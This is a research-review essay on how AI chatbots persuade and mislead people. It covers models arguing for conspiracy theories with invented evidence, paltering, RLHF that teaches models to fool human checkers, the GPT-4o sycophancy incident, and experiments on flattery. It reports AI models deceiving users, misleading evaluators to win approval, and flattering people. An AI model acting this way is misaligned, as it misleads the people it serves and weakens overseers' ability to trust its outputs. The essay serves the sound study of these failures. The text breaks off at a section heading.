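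The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory often made people think it might be partly true, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), said it had given them more new information, and found it more collaborative. They judged the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale with the misleading chatbot and by 0.37 with the debunking one. The second experiment found a similar gap in trust, but it could be due to chance. However, the paper also reports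 a pooled analysis of all four experiments in which ratings were higher and trust slightly greater after debunking, and it does not explain the conflict. The evidence that people trust an AI more for misleading them is therefore weak, but nothing suggests that they noticed they were being misled and trusted it much less.

People who initially trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

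### Corrections and public posts

After a chatbot tried to convince participants of a conspiracy theory, they all learned that it might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims. One participant had begun 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after the correction.

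In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. The fourth experiment suggests that people weren't simply agreeing with whichever chatbot spoke last, because belief stayed down when participants who had heard the case against their theory also had a correcting conversation. But the conditions were ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, addressed each false claim and began by disclosing the deception, none of which happens when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

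In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Nobody published their posts. After debunking, the proportion of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After bunking by Claude, Gemini or Grok, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model argued its assigned side, debunking shifted the posts about three times as much as bunking.

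The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. They doubt that participants were trying to please them, since that would also have inflated the effect of bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory). But participants may have assumed that researchers disapprove of spreading conspiracy theories. That would discourage posts supporting the theories and encourage posts against them, which is the pattern the experiment found.

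### Telling the model to be truthful

The third experiment used standard GPT-4o but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. The new instructions required it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Its arguments for the conspiracy theories now raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them lowered belief about as much as before. The model could evidently tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction.

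With the prompt, the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these cases it often started by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations it raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of the standard model's effect. On these figures, somewhat more than half of the improvement came from weaker arguments, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to the model changing sides. The split is only approximate, because the theories the model abandoned were probably the hardest to defend.

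The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the truthful or the standard prompt. They recruited the third group separately, and its members were about eleven years younger on average. But debunking worked equally well in both groups, so a difference between the participants probably does not explain the result.

Much of what remained seems to be paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A model could truthfully tell someone that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first Moon landing and that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, while leaving out the Moon rocks that laboratories around the world have studied. In the most accurate quarter of the truth-constrained conversations, the model still raised belief by 5.1 points. An argument can use only true claims to support a false conclusion, so a fact-checker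 who examines the claims one at a time may find no errors.

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a stricter rule built in. Although its instructions allowed it to lie, only 3.6% of its claims were false when it was supposed to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined the task in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The other three models in that experiment show that developers were not routinely building in such behaviour.

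### When truth has an advantage

An earlier experiment found that deceptive AI explanations could be more persuasive than honest ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate how true statements were on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older model. The verdicts and explanations were sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

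For false news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, which may partly reflect how much room the ratings had to change. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can raise their rating only a little when an honest AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting with people who were unsure.

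Their choice of participants may also have hidden an advantage for true claims, because people who are unsure often know too little to spot a false one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. On the questions people felt least sure about, the chatbot persuaded them 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference within the margin of error. On questions where people felt confident and weren't told afterwards who had been right, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong.

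The advantage disappeared when the AI stated an answer without arguing for it. Arguing for a false claim seems to expose some of its weaknesses. AI may be better than people at hiding those weaknesses. In another of these experiments, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, but that difference could be due to chance.

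### Sound reasoning from false premises

Several results suggest that the participants were doing some reasoning, even though true and false cases had similar effects. Debunking failed without counterevidence. Danry and colleagues also compared explanations that would prove the verdict if true with explanations that would not. For a headline about a speech a minister gave last week, "false, because the minister died in 2010" is the first kind and "false, because the minister is unpopular" is the second. Deceptive explanations of the second kind were less effective at making people believe false headlines, though the researchers found no significant difference for true headlines.

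The truthful prompt also resembles the classic test that compares strong and weak arguments. With or without it, GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and made about 12 substantive, checkable claims. Yet the truthful version was less persuasive even when it did argue for a conspiracy theory. If people had responded only to the amount of text or the number of claims, the two versions should have been equally persuasive. This is not conclusive, however, because the truthful version may have sounded less certain.

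The most plausible reading is that participants weighed what the evidence would show if it were true, and mostly assumed it was. They resemble the partner in Susser and colleagues' example, who cleans the house in the mistaken belief that a mother is coming to visit. Their reasoning worked, so the AI-generated text did not literally bypass it.

One objection is that reasoning includes deciding whom to believe. The consent form had warned participants that the information might be inaccurate, and many still accepted claims from Gemini and Grok that were mostly invented. But they had only a few minutes and little information to judge the claims by, and a chatbot's lies can be more persuasive when people trust it because it is usually accurate. Invented evidence is manipulative in any case under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Paltering can also be manipulation on Klenk's account, because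 the palterer does not care whether the chosen facts reveal the real reasons for or against a belief.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. Their results suggest that this could help, but it would not protect people against a valid argument based on an invented fact. Instructing the model to be truthful addresses invented facts directly and takes almost no effort, but anyone who wants to mislead people will leave the instruction out. A refusal built into the model is harder to remove, but it relies on the developer's model to identify which theories are false, and a few, like MK-Ultra, turn out to be true.

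## Wrong answers that people accept

In the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories, researchers told the models to change people's minds. Most people who consult a chatbot want an answer, and nobody has told the model to persuade them. They may still accept a wrong answer because the error is hard to see or because they don't look for it.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Training a model on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that raters believe are right, including some that are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model's mistakes more convincing. It compared small models before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers.

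In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

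The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted people's judgements of similar answers, and the other predicted the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which was similar to how the students checked them.

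| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the answers became barely more correct. In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss would have.

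People put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after it was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the errors had become harder to find. Before training, the model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One reader cited invented statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the programmers wrote while failing many others.

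It is less clear how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning of it, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models therefore had little basis for rewarding correct answers and instead rewarded answers that sounded correct. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training on general preferences raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges or retrain the programming model.

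Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that human raters do not have time to check long documents. The critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly exaggerates the effect.

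The two results are fairly consistent, since approval is much more reliable when whoever gives it can check the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models misled people far less often. The remedy is to give raters and reward models a way to check answers, which is easier for a story or a program than for a medical forecast.

### Indifference to truth

A model can give a wrong answer because its information is wrong, or because training has made its answers depend less on the information it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the second problem in *Machine Bullshit*. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth.

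Their Bullshit Index compares two things. The first is *p*, the probability the model gives to a statement when the researchers put it as a multiple-choice question. The second is *y*, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells them that it is false. If *r* is the correlation between the two across many statements, then:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Suppose a shopping assistant estimates a 90% probability that each of five phones supports 5G and a 10% probability for each of five others. If it tells customers that the first five do and the others don't, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it says that nine of the ten do, including all of the first five, *r* falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A low score does not prove honesty, though. An assistant that always stated the opposite of its estimates would also score 0, because its statements would still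 depend on those estimates.

Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. They used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a customer wanted a particular feature and could see only the prices. The assistant had information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, information showing that it lacked the feature, or inconclusive information. When the information was inconclusive, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the model claimed that it had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after.

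The index rose by about 0.29. According to the researchers, the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating.

Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also became more common, and after training it was associated with the most harm. In a statistical model of people's choices, paltering was associated with customers losing 0.49 units of benefit before training and 0.89 after. Unsupported claims were associated with a loss of 0.58 before and 0.53 after, while empty rhetoric made no detectable difference.

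These effects may be weaker elsewhere, because the customers in these scenarios could not check anything, and training on approval should work worst under that condition. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four measured kinds of misleading language increased by only 8% to 10%. Human annotators also barely agreed on what counted as misleading language (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the AI labeller matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases. The results on false product claims are more reliable, because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

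Asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Telling models to serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests increased all four kinds of misleading language, which is worrying for chatbots that sell things.

The index helps separate tricks from honest mistakes, which is difficult under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. A model makes something like an honest mistake when it repeats a false claim to which it assigns a high probability, but not when it asserts whatever will please the user. But only someone with access to the model's probabilities can apply this test, because the user sees the same confident sentence in both cases.

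### What confident wording conveys

Users have to judge an answer's reliability largely from how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. It compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read its explanations.

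A study summarized by UC Irvine (2025) found two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. If a model gives a set of answers a 60% chance of being right and readers give them 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers might correctly guess that a model is right 60% of the time and still not know which answers to reject.

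People overestimated how accurate models' answers were when they read the explanations that models write by default. Steyvers and colleagues report that longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. As with Chaiken's finding on the number of arguments, it is unclear whether readers weighed the additional reasons or only noticed the length.

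When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, so people do pay attention to expressions of doubt. Trusting a confident speaker more than a hesitant one is sensible when the speaker hesitates at the right times, and the default explanations gave readers too little information about the model's confidence. Matching the wording to that confidence is a promising remedy, but it works only if the model's own estimates are accurate and later training doesn't make it sound sure regardless.

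AI advice can also make people less aware of what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

### Following a wrong answer to a puzzle

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven problems whose answers they could check for themselves. Each had an obvious wrong answer and a right one that took some thought. In a problem of this type, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. The obvious answer is that the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

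In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and an intuitive but wrong answer to others. It explained both with the same confidence. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems.

People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers overall than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

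Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result.

The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. The comparison with people working alone is a better guide. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, even though people consulted it on only 52.8% of those problems. If it had no effect when they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is still a large effect on problems that take a moment to check.

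In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They got fewer right, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that hurrying made them worse at telling the chatbot's good advice from bad.

The third experiment tested whether bonuses and feedback would make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. The others received neither.

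| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Problems solved when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems solved when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Problems solved without it | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only problems on which people consulted the chatbot. Bonuses and feedback helped a great deal, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received. People got the bonuses and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which helped. In everyday life, people often find out much later, or never, that an answer was wrong.

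Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave suggest, but did not test, that chatbots should display confidence scores or signs of uncertainty. The suggestion fits what Steyvers and colleagues found.

### Explanations that support right and wrong predictions alike

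In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive wording wins more people over. Each of the 320 participants made 20 judgements based on a short table of facts, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were of similar length. After each judgement, participants learned whether they had been right.

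Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and judge less accurately. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. The extreme style seemed to have a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found its exaggerated language unconvincing, and it also slowed them down considerably.

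In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may be why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not improve their judgements. GPT-4o can write equally plausible accounts of why a student will pass and why the same student will fail, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

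For decisions like these, a prediction alone seems to help people as much as a prediction with a story attached. In earlier work, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they also knew how uncertain a prediction was.

### Challenging the model

An obvious way to check a chatbot's answer is to question the chatbot about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

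When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them that it had been thorough, but did not change its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the large amount of unrequested data could lead users to override their own expert judgement.

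Logs like these show a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses certain tactics. To measure efficacy, the researchers would have needed to compare these consultants with others whose model admitted its mistakes or answered neutrally. The replies also mixed different kinds of influence. Giving more data could be rational persuasion if the data was accurate and relevant, but praising the consultant had no bearing on which brand to choose.

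Downes, a critic of the study, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, it might have been reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its recommendation, as it would be for a business student whose professor disagreed. Newer models may behave differently, and many chatbots have the opposite fault of agreeing too readily with the user.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers, and having separate AI systems criticise the first one's output. Outside checking is the safest, because a model's defence of its own claim adds little independent evidence and a second AI may share the first one's errors.

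Some users stop checking altogether. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) said they stopped evaluating what the AI produced, then depended on it even more when they got stuck. One said the AI began changing so many things at once that it was hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Some felt ashamed of relying on it, and some felt gaslit by its confident errors. These accounts show how the problem can develop over a longer project, but not how common it is. The conclusion that reliance reinforces itself rests on only two of the accounts.

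### Sensible trust or failure to think

People who sensibly trust a good source will sometimes accept a wrong answer, so accepting one is not always a failure of reasoning. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system can be the best policy when it is usually better than the person using it.

Their first experiment illustrates this by accident. The chatbot was right about half the time, so copying every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% people scored alone. The participants also did not know how often it would be wrong, and many had probably found ChatGPT more reliable than that. Copying its answers was not foolish, although they would have done better by checking them.

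To show that people failed to think, researchers have to show that those people could have caught an error fairly easily and did not try. Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest. The researchers randomly assigned some people to receive bonuses and feedback, and this group accepted more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones than the group that received neither. Many of them must have been examining the answers, because if feedback had simply taught them to distrust the chatbot, they would have rejected more of its right answers too. Since assignment was random, the group without bonuses or feedback presumably included just as many people who could have caught those errors, and some of them evidently did not use that ability.

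That may have been reasonable, since they had no bonus at stake and no sign that the chatbot was unreliable. The experiment also doesn't explain why people with both bonuses and feedback still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers. They may not have checked, or they may have checked and found the explanation convincing. Asking them to write down their reasoning, or recording what they did before answering, would help show which happened.

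The people in Wen and colleagues' study, by contrast, were there only to check answers, earned more for checking well, and used the time they had. After the model was trained, they accepted more wrong answers because its arguments had improved but its answers had not. The other studies don't show whether people accepted wrong answers because they trusted the AI or because they didn't think. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, which can be too high even in someone who has thought hard, and Marusich and colleagues' participants had good reason to follow an AI that was usually right. The consultants who questioned GPT-4 were plainly thinking, but it is unclear from the logs whether those who gave in had been convinced or worn down.

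The right remedy depends on whether people are able to check an answer. Bonuses and quick feedback can help those who are able to but don't bother. They help much less when someone has three minutes to verify a claim about a long document. That person needs more time, better tools or a model that signals when an answer is uncertain.

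## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o update and the advice experiments

People can also accept a wrong answer because they believed it before they asked. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, mostly leaves people with views they already held, and it can happen without any false statements.

Researchers first measured sycophancy as agreement with factual errors, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader kind, called social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. In one of the paper's examples, the model flatters a user by contradicting them: the user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

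### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained about its flattery, and some of the replies they shared were alarming. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

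OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and discussed the training.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

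OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each signal, but invented numbers show how a moderate change in the weights could reverse what the model learns. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs data carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1).

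OpenAI's release checks did not catch the sycophancy and included no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. If people like flattery, these measures will favour it, just as the training did.

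OpenAI responded late on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The company also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It planned an optional early trial for some users, promised to announce even subtle updates, and said it would let users choose among several default personalities.

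The incident shows how training a model on approval can make it more likely to flatter. We can't tell from the incident how well the flattery persuaded users, because nobody compared them with similar people who did not use the update.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which newer models have since surpassed. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that models did so 49% more often, which seems to mean 49 percentage points, because its chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. If so, the models endorsed the action about 88% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

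The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Given 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

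The Decoder gives a mild example from the Reddit posts, in which someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o said the person had done nothing wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. For a typical model, that was 885 replies to the general requests and 1,432 to the harmful statements. The rates therefore don't show that models endorse nearly half of all the harmful plans people describe to them.

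Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments show sycophancy affecting people's behaviour, but questions the human baseline, because highly rated comments by strangers may not resemble how people respond to someone they know, and because people flatter one another too. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng adds that making models less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathic and less useful.

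In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because users often expect AI to be neutral. The results held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They leave open whether friends would agree more or less than strangers.

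Meng's objection is a good reason not to read the 49% as a measure of how much worse a chatbot is than a friend. But people know their friends are on their side and can allow for it, whereas participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

More recent measurements suggest that sycophancy is still common. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies 60 standard messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their own experiment, where 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's side. They found no upward trend over time.

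Sycophancy may be worse on political topics. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used other language models to play users who had different political outlooks but never stated their ideology. In conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view 60% to 90% of the time. They also expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts depending on the user.

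### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how this affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model instructed either to affirm their behaviour or to disapprove of it.

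Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who received the sycophantic response and those who received the other one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right (points) | Willingness to make amends (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
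| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people could rely on their own memories. The responses also affected the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received the critical response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

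Warm and neutral replies affected people's judgements equally, so a friendly tone did not explain the result. This partly answers Meng's worry about empathy, because a model could keep a warm tone and still disagree. It also made no difference whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI, although they trusted the supposed human more.

People rated the flattering model's responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

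The main weakness is that the experiments compared a model that approved of what people had done with one that disapproved. The gap could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, from criticism making them less sure, or from both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral response, but found that readers often took it as approval. Nobody had established who was right in the real disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

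### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Their control group chatted about dogs and cats, which let them measure the effects of flattery and criticism separately. The first experiment involved 1,083 Americans and conversations with GPT-4o about gun control. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) gives the results. A chatbot told to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot told to challenge people's views made them 2.28 points less extreme.

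Flattery and criticism thus had effects of similar size in opposite directions. If the same was true of the quarrels, flattery explains only about half of the differences Cheng and colleagues found.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme. The effects come from models instructed to agree, and ordinary chatbots may have weaker effects.

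The second experiment, with GPT-5, extended the work to abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third tested which part of sycophancy changes people's minds. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some chatbots agreed with the participant and others disagreed, and within each group some gave facts while others only validated or disputed the person's view.

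People's views became more extreme with the agreeing chatbot than with the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation, while one-sided facts affected what they believed. This fits the British experiments on political persuasion, in which models were also most persuasive when they concentrated on facts.

Participants saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that disagreed as highly biased, although both were instructed to take a side. Sycophancy also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

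### Three weeks of agreement

Myra Cheng, the lead author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. An experiment with a single conversation cannot test this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had no AI conversations, and the others each had twelve with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose topics on which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

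By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral AI. People with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure.

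Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one did not make people significantly more certain of their views or less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead them to blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so these results do not contradict theirs, but they strengthen the suspicion that much of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the critical model.

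### Flattering advice that still informs

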